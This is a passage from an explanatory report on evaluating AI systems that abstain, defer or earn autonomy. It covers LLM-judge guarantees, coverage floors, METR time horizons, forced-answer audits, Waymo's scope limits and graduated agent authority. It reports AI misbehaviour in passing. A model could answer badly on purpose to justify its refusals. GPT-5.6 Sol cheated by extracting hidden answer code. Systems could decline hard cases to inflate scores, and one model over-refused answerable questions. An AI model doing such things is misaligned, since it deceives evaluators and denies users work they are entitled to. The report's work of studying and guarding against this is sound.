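| GPT-4 answers when it reports at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold that just meets the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
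| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The guarantee was required to hold at least 90 percent of the time, and it did. The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 81.5 percent of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2 percent on the pairs the system judged.

These were models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger judges should cover more. But the guarantee concerns only agreement and sets no minimum for coverage. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a successor to this work, shows how low coverage can be. Its method presents each pair of responses to the judge in both orders and treats disagreement between the two verdicts as uncertainty, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. The next table gives coverage on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged comparisons, under different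 error limits.

| Error limit | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |

The smaller judge met the 5 percent error limit by deciding only about 18 of every 1,000 comparisons. A minimum coverage requirement of 50 percent would have disqualified the smaller judge at the 5 and 10 percent limits, and the larger judge at the 5 percent limit. SCOPE's guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it holds on average over possible calibration samples rather than for a stated share of them.

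*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, aims to raise coverage without loosening the error limit. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again before abstaining. Its coverage on factual questions was substantially higher than that of a judge that only searched its memory.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that must choose among up to 20 responses. With so many options, higher confidence no longer reliably means higher agreement, which undermines the step-by-step search for a threshold. The method first narrows the options to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer, and the judge then picks from it or abstains. If each stage works at least 90 percent of the time, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

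### Requiring both at once

A joint requirement sets a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a way to certify both.

Their procedure tests a fixed list of settings on labelled cases that were not used to build the system. For each setting, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate and a lower bound on coverage. Among the settings where both bounds meet the requirements, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed value after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. If no setting qualifies, it returns "INFEASIBLE".

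The proof requires at least 32 × ln(32m/δ) / c labelled cases, where m is the number of settings and c is the coverage floor. With 35 settings and δ = 0.05, that is about 640 cases for a 50 percent floor and about 3,200 for a 10 percent floor. Having that many cases doesn't ensure that any setting will pass.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the MAPIE software library, sets a minimum coverage requirement for an imaginary judge that decides whether answers contain invented information. The judge may abstain on at most 20 percent of cases. Its precision must be at least 80 percent when it labels an answer as containing invented information, and at least 85 percent when it labels an answer as free of it. All three requirements must hold with 90 percent confidence.

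Three pairs of thresholds passed. With the pair that led to the fewest abstentions, the judge declined 8.1 percent of the test cases and had precision of 87.3 and 92.9 percent. The judge's scores were simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't show how good real judges are.

Methods that guarantee both coverage and error rate are still uncommon. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) specifies targets for both in systems that return a set of possible answers. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), on safety-critical work, notes that the studies it reviews maximize or report coverage but don't guarantee it alongside the error rate. It adds a requirement for both.

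### When both targets cannot be met

A failed joint test can have three causes, and each calls for a different response.

A good system can fail certification because there is too little data, and the remedy is to collect more. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that if a system's true precision is 95 percent, an evaluator needs 179 answered cases for an 80 percent chance of certifying 90 percent precision. Certifying fifty groups of cases separately takes 450 answered cases per group, or 13,407 per group if true precision is only 91 percent.

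The system may also have a poor confidence score. At 50 percent coverage, System A has 84.8 percent precision with the crude score and would have 100 percent with an ideal one. Developers could therefore reach a target of 90 percent precision at that coverage by improving the score, without changing A's answers.

Or the answers themselves may not be good enough. Even with an ideal confidence score, precision cannot exceed overall accuracy divided by coverage. If System B answered everything and got 60 percent of the hard cases right, it would be right on 67.6 percent overall. At 80 percent coverage, its precision could then be at most 84.5 percent, whatever the threshold. To reach 90 percent, B would need better answers, perhaps through web search or more training.

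Until someone fixes the cause, the system should not handle these cases on its own. SCOPE abstains on everything by default when no threshold qualifies, which is safe as long as people can take all the cases. The people responsible could also relax a target, but they should say so and explain why, since dropping the coverage minimum without telling anyone would again let the system look reliable by answering only easy cases.

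### How a single floor can fail

A minimum coverage requirement can force a system to guess where errors are harmful. In the German study of eye screening, IDx-DR covered only two thirds of patients. A 90 percent minimum would have pushed it to grade photographs it had rejected for good reason. Better photographs would have raised coverage without that danger. Evaluators should therefore exclude cases that nobody could answer from the total, and consider the harm of a wrong answer when they set the minimum.

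A system can also fall below its floor when the mix of cases changes. Under the 50 percent floor, B answers all the easy cases and 37.5 percent of the hard ones. Suppose the share of easy cases drops from 20 to 5 percent and B still accepts the same share of each kind. Its coverage falls to 40.6 percent and its precision to 64.7 percent. An operator would notice the lower coverage at once, because measuring it requires no labels. Lowering the threshold would restore coverage to 50 percent, but precision would fall further, to 63.8 percent.

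The statistical guarantees don't cover such changes, because they apply only when future cases resemble the calibration sample. A mild change may do little damage. When Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on outputs from some chatbots and tested them on outputs from others, agreement still reached the target more than 90 percent of the time, with slightly lower coverage.

A minimum coverage requirement can reward meaningless answers when inputs change drastically. Pugnana and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures made of random dots, which a good system should always decline. Even the method that declined most often answered 22 percent of them on average. Coverage was too high, but those answers would have counted toward the minimum.

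A system can also meet an overall coverage minimum while answering few cases of one kind. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven datasets in which one of two classes made up at most a quarter of the cases. At a coverage target of 70 percent, 11 of the 18 methods answered fewer than about 35 percent of the cases in the rarer class. SelectiveNet answered only about 26 percent of them, while meeting or nearly meeting its overall target.

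Finally, an operator can meet a coverage floor by adding easy cases. If the operator adds 800 easy cases to the original 1,000, B can answer 1,000 of 1,800, or 55.6 percent. At its usual accuracy, it would get 980 of them right. B would then pass a joint requirement of 95 percent precision and 50 percent coverage while declining all 800 hard cases. A separate floor for each difficulty band would reveal this.

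## How can an evaluation make sure hard cases are included?

An operator can meet an overall coverage floor by adding easy cases, so an evaluator has to control the mix of cases and look at the hard ones separately. To do this, the evaluator sorts the cases into *difficulty bands*, each containing cases of similar difficulty. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the test, the evaluator defines the bands using a measure that doesn't depend on which cases the system answers.
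2. Someone other than the system or its operator draws cases at random from each band.
3. The system has to answer every case, or at least a minimum share of each band.
4. The evaluator reports precision and coverage for each band.
5. The evaluator combines the bands, giving each one the weight it has in real use.

If a band makes up a share w of real cases, and the system has coverage c and precision p in that band, then:

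Overall coverage = sum of (w × c) over all bands

Overall precision = sum of (w × c × p) / sum of (w × c)

In the 1,000-case example, suppose the evaluator requires System B to answer every case, and it gets 60 percent of the hard ones right. The table gives both systems' precision under two sets of weights.

| | Easy band | Hard band | Real use is 20% easy, 80% hard | Real use is 70% easy, 30% hard |
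|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 75.25% | 80% | 91.9% |
| System B | 98% | 60% | 67.6% | 86.6% |

B now trails A by 12.4 points instead of leading by 18. The weights change both scores a lot, but A is ahead under any weights because it is better in both bands.

If the evaluator requires only 50 percent coverage in each band, B can decline half of the hard cases. With the 20/80 weights, B then has 60 percent coverage and 72.7 percent precision, while A has 83.2 percent precision at the same coverage. Adding 800 easy cases no longer helps B, because if it declined every hard case, its coverage of the hard band would still be zero.

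The test set doesn't need the same mix of cases as real use. An evaluator can include extra cases of a rare but important kind, then weight the results to match real use. This requires knowing what real use looks like, and existing test sets are a poor guide. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of employment. Management made up only 1.4 percent of the examples, although 88 percent of management work is digital. An unweighted average over these benchmarks would mostly measure how well agents program.

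### Ways of fixing difficulty

The time a skilled person needs for a task is an intuitive measure of its difficulty, and an evaluator can record it before any model tries the task. But Wang and colleagues point out that this time also depends on the person, and they prefer to count the distinct steps in the work. To check this measure, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6 percent of comparisons. However, counting steps gives a trivial step the same weight as a very hard one.

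Human error rates suit short questions that everyone answers in a few seconds, such as classifying a photograph. They also depend on who answers. In the study of eye photographs described earlier, readers disagreed widely about which images were usable, so choosing different readers could move many images from one band to another.

Both human measures fail when a case is easy for people and hard for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that human time correlated little with AI success on questions about videos. An "easy" band of such questions could contain many that a model can't answer. A system could decline those and still answer everything in the "hard" band, so the easy band needs a coverage floor too.

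An evaluator can sort cases into difficulty bands by how many other models get each one right, but the bands then reflect the weaknesses of those particular models and shift whenever the evaluator adds a new one. Questions with a wrong answer key will also look hard, because good models' correct answers are marked wrong. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions, contain errors, rising to 57 percent in virology. If such questions collect in the hardest band, a system that declines to answer them may be showing good judgement.

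Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the chance p of a right answer follows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of which systems got which questions right. Systems that answered different questions can then be compared on one scale, as long as enough of the questions overlap.

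This simple version gives each question the same difficulty for every model. If one model is better at law and another at chemistry, no single ordering of the questions by difficulty is right for both. The simple version can also overrate a system that chooses which questions to answer. Suppose a system answers one question correctly and declines another that is equally difficult. If the statistician treats the declined question as missing data, the system gets credit for the first and loses nothing for the second.

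No single measure of difficulty is reliable on its own, so a reasonable approach is to set difficulty bands by how long people take or how often they make mistakes, then check that models succeed less often in each harder band.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the *50 percent time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people take to do tasks that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

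METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then tries each task six times. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so an agent can't improve its horizon by skipping the long tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, in which t is the human time and α and β are numbers estimated for each agent:

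ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50 percent horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent's 80 percent horizon is only about 26 minutes, which is the more relevant figure for a user who needs reliable work.

An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

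Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI. The time a task takes humans was a good predictor of its difficulty overall, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who put 5-minute and 20-minute tasks in separate bands would have two bands of roughly the same difficulty.

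The human times are also uncertain. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable measurements. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

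That trend has been steep. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

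Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the new tests include open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A test that sorted tasks only by length would mix this kind of work with programming tasks on which models do much better.

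METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation and from differences in how each company defines success, but it is still too large to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon for a whole job.

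METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different absolute time horizons. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a boundary between "easy" and "hard" from software in other fields.

### Comparing results on different tasks

ForecastBench, a test of how well people and AI models predict events, changes its questions from round to round. Forecasters who join at different times therefore face different questions, and those who happen to get easy ones will look more skilled than they are.

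A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted score treats each result as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, then subtracts the question effect. The next table illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Own Brier score | Average forecaster's score on the same questions | Difference |
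|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 worse |
| Forecaster Y | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 better |

Y is the better forecaster even though X has the better raw score. The adjustment works well when chance or timing decides who gets which questions. It works less well when forecasters choose their own questions, because they can use knowledge that the adjustment doesn't account for, as surgeons could when choosing patients.

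Evaluations of coding agents need a similar correction, because the agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on its own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

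An agent with those two success rates would complete about 68 percent of its tasks if four fifths of them were checks, but about 36 percent if four fifths were inference coding, even though it would be equally capable in both cases.

Those figures count completed tasks. Another common measure is the share of an agent's proposed code changes that programmers accept, which depends on task type in the same way. Suppose two agents each propose 100 changes:

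| | Documentation accepted | New features accepted | All accepted | With both types weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85% | 65% |
| Agent Y | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% | 72.5% |

Agent Y does better on both types of work but has a much lower overall rate, because it mostly attempts new features. Even the breakdown by type leaves out tasks that an agent abandoned before proposing a change. A fair comparison would give both agents the same tasks and count the abandoned ones.

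### Forcing answers to a sample of declined cases

Coverage figures for each band show how many hard cases a system declined, but not whether it could have answered them. A *forced-answer audit* can find out. The evaluator draws a random sample of the declined cases, makes the system answer them, and grades the answers. If f is the share it gets right, then:

Estimated accuracy on all cases = coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × f

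Suppose an evaluator makes B answer 100 of the 800 cases it declined, and B gets 60 right. B's estimated accuracy on the full set is then 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 67.6 percent, although the evaluator has graded only 300 answers.

Whether B should have answered those cases depends on the error penalty. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50 percent, so B declined cases that were worth attempting. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. B could not answer that reliably, so it was right to decline, at least on average.

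However, an average can hide two very different groups of answers. B's confidence might be very high for 60 of the 100 answers and very low for the rest, in which case it should answer those 60 at either penalty. The evaluator can check this by requiring a confidence score with each forced answer and seeing whether correct answers have higher scores.

In the experiments described earlier, models differed widely in whether their refusals were justified. The small Qwen model whose training had collapsed declined questions it could answer, whereas most of the refusals by models trained with TruthRL were sensible. GPT-4o was in between, as it would have been right on about 60 percent of the multiple-choice questions it declined, compared with 25 percent from guessing.

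The evaluator should leave out questions that have no answer, since forcing the system to answer them only produces made-up answers. Policy refusals also need separate treatment, because a forced answer to a request for help with a weapon would be dangerous even in a test if anyone could read it.

A system could also defeat the audit by answering badly on purpose, which would make its refusals look justified. One defence is to collect an answer to every case before the system chooses which to release, so that it has no information about which answers will count when it produces them. This isn't always possible with a finished product that doesn't expose its unreleased answers.

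Forcing a system to answer is unsafe when someone might act on the answer. A program that has to name a drug dose without knowing the patient's weight could cause an overdose, and an agent that has to finish a job it doesn't understand could delete files or send money. In live use, the operator can record what the system would have answered, hide it from the user, and give the case to a person as usual. The evaluator later compares the hidden answer with the correct one. A system that reads medical images could be tested on stored images of patients whom doctors have already examined, and an agent can work on a copy of the software that isn't connected to real accounts.

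### Minimum coverage for groups of people

An evaluator can set a floor for each group of people, just as for each difficulty band. This matters because abstaining can help some groups much less than others, as the chest X-ray study found. But comparing groups by coverage alone can mislead if their cases differ in difficulty.

Suppose a system answers 95 percent of easy cases and 50 percent of hard ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 80 percent of cases are easy in one group and only 20 percent are in another, the system's coverage is 86 percent for the first group and 59 percent for the second, although it treats equally difficult cases the same. The second group may need more doctors because it gets fewer answers, but changing the system's threshold for that group wouldn't make its cases easier.

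If the system answered only 30 percent of the second group's hard cases, the difference would be harder to justify. Ravikumar therefore recommends comparing groups on equally difficult questions and reporting precision as well as abstention for each group. If the system declines more of one group's hard cases and is more precise on those it answers, it may be applying a stricter standard to that group. Requiring the system to answer the cases it declined from each group would test this more directly.

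Like any other floor, a group floor can force a system to guess. The method of Casacuberta and Kanade avoids this by limiting abstention relative to a comparison set, but their guarantee allows a margin of error ε measured against the whole population. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, abstention can therefore exceed the best achievable rate by:

ε / s

When ε is 0.01, that is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but 50 points for one that makes up 2 percent. The smallest groups are the least protected unless the developer makes ε much smaller, which takes more data and computation.

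### How difficulty bands can fail

Dividing a test into bands leaves fewer cases in each. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals, again calculated with Wilson's formula, for a system that answers 60 percent of the cases in a band correctly.

| Cases in the band | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 800 | 480 | 57% to 63% |

With only 20 hard cases, a score of 60 percent for B would not rule out a true rate of 75.25 percent, the same as A's. Four difficulty bands and five groups of people make 20 combinations, so a test with 100 cases in each would need 2,000 cases. Ravikumar suggests reporting intervals wherever bands are close enough to change a ranking.

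Running the same tasks again is a poor substitute for adding more tasks. Once an agent has failed a task twice, a third attempt adds little information. In METR's data, an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would have happened only about 60 percent of the time if the attempts had been independent.

Wider bands contain more cases, but they again let a system look reliable by answering only the easier ones. Suppose B would get 75 percent of one half of the hard band right and 45 percent of the other half. With a 50 percent floor, it can answer only the easier half and report 75 percent precision on "hard" cases, almost the same as A's. A forced-answer audit would show that B gets only 45 percent of the rest right. An evaluator who can't use narrow bands should at least run that audit or require answers to everything.

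An operator who decides how hard each case is can also mark easy cases as hard, filling the hard band with cases the system can answer. New York's hospitals had a similar opportunity when they recorded their own patients' illnesses. The person who assigns the labels should have no stake in the result, and a second person should check a sample of the labels.

A system can make hard tasks easy by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. If an evaluator counted them as successes, the results for the hard band would reflect the model's ability to cheat.

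Finally, a fixed test becomes easy as models improve. In early 2026, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks and the best models were close to completing everything in it. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small analysis choices also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

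Adding harder tasks, as METR did in November, makes it possible to tell strong models apart again. But longer tasks are expensive to time, so evaluators must rely more on experts' guesses about how long they take. New tasks also make it difficult to compare new scores with old ones. To help with this, evaluators can keep some of the old tasks in the new test and give the new tasks to a few older models. If those models perform very differently on the new "hard" band than on the old one, the label no longer means the same thing.

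## Which limits should people set rather than the system?

A system that chooses its cases, its confidence threshold and what counts as too hard can also control its own score. In the 1,000-case example, suppose System B's developer declares the 800 hard cases out of scope. B gives the same answers as before, with the same 98 percent precision, but it now has 100 percent coverage of the remaining 200 cases and passes any coverage floor.

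People can prevent this by setting their own upper limits on how hard a case the system may take, how many cases it may hand to reviewers, and how much independence it can gain from a good record.

### A ceiling on scope

A scope ceiling marks the hardest kind of case that people allow a system to handle. They expect it to decline anything above that line. Declining a case below the line counts against it, because the evaluator measures coverage like this:

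Coverage within scope = cases answered below the ceiling / all cases below the ceiling

Suppose people divide the 800 hard cases into 500 moderately hard and 300 very hard ones, and bar both systems from the very hard ones. System A answers all 700 remaining cases. System B answers 200 of them, so its coverage within scope is 28.6 percent instead of the 100 percent its developer could claim.

Driverless cars already work under such limits. Each has an *operational design domain*, the set of places, roads and conditions in which it may drive itself. In California, a company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to widen this domain, even if its cars have a good record where they already drive. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, got this approval for more of Northern and Southern California on 21 November 2025, according to its *Advice Letter 0004*. It then had to submit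 an updated passenger safety plan to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which accepted the plan on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

The cars' crash rates also have to be compared with those of humans doing similarly difficult driving. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes with a reported injury per million miles, up to December 2025.

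| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | −64% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | −80% |
| All four | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

The human rate in San Francisco is nearly four times the rate in Phoenix. Comparing the San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show a reduction of 61 percent instead of 90. The weighting also removes much of the advantage Waymo could gain by keeping to quiet areas. But like New York's adjustment for surgeons, it can't account for the trips the cars never took.

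The benchmark depends on some judgement. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 73 percent. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, and it pools miles driven by many versions of its software.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35 percent in that city. The institute counted crashes that a driver would probably report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, so its figure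 doesn't contradict Waymo's 90 percent. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used.

The IIHS could study only Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains that no other major operator volunteers its driverless mileage. These companies report their crashes, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

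### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept running on surface streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

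According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The regulator therefore limited the system's scope from outside and left the rest of the permitted domain unchanged.

Waymo's overall safety record was excellent at the time. Its latest figures, which cover more than 270 million miles through June 2026, show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. But Waymo compares its cars with human driving on surface streets, so these figures are weak evidence about safety on freeways and even weaker evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

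The incidents also show why a system can't always set this limit for itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. A car can't decline a situation it doesn't recognize as a problem. "No freeways" is a cruder rule than "no construction zones", but it is much easier to enforce because a map shows where the freeways are.

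### A ceiling on deferrals

A system can also protect its score by handing over more cases than people have time to check. A coverage floor doesn't always prevent this, because it limits abstentions only as a share of all cases, while reviewers have a fixed number of hours. Under a 70 percent floor, a system that receives 1,000 cases a day may hand over 300. If it receives 2,000, it may hand over 600, and a team with time for 300 will have to rush or fall behind.

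Tomašev and colleagues relate this to the *span of control*, a term from management research for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They want organizations to determine how many AI agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. The number will vary with the field and with how much harm a mistake would do.

Once people have set the limit, the system needs a good way to choose which cases to hand over. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate how likely the system and a person each are to get a case right. An ordinary confidence threshold hands over the cases on which the system is least confident, but these may be too hard for the person too. Suppose the system has a 40 percent chance of getting one case right and the person has a 45 percent chance, while on another case the chances are 60 and 90 percent. If the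 person has time for only one, they should take the second, where their help adds 30 percentage points instead of 5.

The earlier rule for sharing work with a person includes a cost for the person's time. If that time is limited, the operator can raise the cost until the number of deferrals fits within it. The cost then reflects how scarce reviews are as well as the wages paid for them.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose System A gets 60 percent right in one half of the hard cases and 90.5 percent right in the other, which averages to its usual 75.25 percent. A person gets 80 percent right in each half.

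| Cases handed to the person | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 100 hard cases at random | about 805 |
| 100 from A's weaker half | 820 |
| All 400 from A's weaker half | 880 |
| All 800 hard cases | 838 |

Reviewing a hundred well-chosen cases adds four times as many right answers as reviewing a hundred random ones. Giving a person every hard case takes twice as much of their time as giving them the weaker half, and produces a worse result.

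The problem is harder with a team because reviewers differ in skill and available time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called DeCCaF. It learns from past decisions how likely people are to make a mistake on a given case, and needs only one person's decision per case. It then divides the cases among the system and the reviewers to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

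They tested it on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts. On average, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent compared with other methods. That is a useful gain from better assignment alone, but a test with simulated analysts can't show how real ones would perform when tired or hurried.

A workload limit also needs a rule for cases left over when reviewers can take no more. If the system answers those cases itself, the limit forces it to guess. When mistakes are serious, a case should wait for a reviewer unless the delay would do more harm than the system's likely errors. If the queue keeps growing, the operator has to add reviewers or accept fewer cases.

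### A ceiling on earned authority

An agent can build a good reputation on easy tasks, so a clean record shouldn't automatically earn it freedom on hard ones. Even a clean record on hard tasks may be too short to justify some kinds of freedom. Suppose a wrong action that nobody can undo does 9,999 times as much harm as a right one does good. By Chow's rule, the agent should act only if its chance of being right is above 99.99 percent. It would need to complete about 30,000 tasks of that kind without an error to show that it is right that often. After 200 clean tasks, its true error rate could still be about 1.5 percent.

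Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*, in which agents with better reputations work under less supervision. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, a high enough score could earn an agent standing permission. But in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, even a high-scoring agent would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. A sudden fall in an agent's reputation would cancel its permissions immediately. They have not tested this design.

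Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, sets out more detailed rules. An agent's credentials would include a *mandate ceiling* of 1, 2 or 3, which limits its authority. Software would keep tamper-evident records of its work and score it from 0 to 1 on five qualities:

- how well its stated confidence predicts whether the software will allow its actions
- whether it asks for help at the right moments
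- how often it reaches its goals
- how rarely it has to reverse its own decisions
- whether it adapts after the software blocks an action

A new agent starts at 0.5 on each of five scores. The software may recommend raising the ceiling by one level if all five are high enough, each is based on at least 20 sessions, none is falling and nothing has gone seriously wrong in the past 30 days. A person must approve every increase, and operators can't turn off that requirement. High scores also fall toward 0.5 while an agent is idle. In Sato's example, a score of 0.88 for asking for help drops to 0.69 after 45 days, which is halfway back to 0.5.

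The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard, and expires on 5 March 2027. The figures in its worked example are illustrative, not test results.

Several details need more work. If an agent urgently asks for help and nobody responds in time, its judgement score falls sharply, so an agent could lose points for asking just because reviewers are scarce. One rule forbids scores from rising during inactivity, but another lets a score below 0.5 drift back up, so a bad agent could improve its record by doing nothing. Promotion also requires too little evidence. In the worked example, an agent reaches the top level after achieving its goal in 26 of 30 sessions, and a 95 percent confidence interval for that success rate runs from 70 to 95 percent.

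Sato's mandate ceiling can also rise to its maximum as an agent's record improves, so it is not a fixed cap on what the agent can earn. In *Earned, Not Configured*, the blogger shyanming separates the fixed cap from the earned level more clearly. An organization's policy sets the most independence that a type of action can ever have, and the agent's record sets its current level within that limit. The types depend on how hard an action is to undo. Agents can read data freely, but an irreversible action always needs a person, however confident the agent sounds.

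The two proposals differ most on how to reduce an agent's authority. Shyanming would lower the agent's level as soon as an incident occurs and review the decision afterwards. Sato would automate only the least urgent reductions and make the more urgent ones wait for a person. Shyanming's order seems safer, since a mistaken reduction causes some delay, while a mistaken wait could allow more damage. Shyanming reports that another engineer built a version of this scheme for an agent that responds to computer outages, but gives no measurements.

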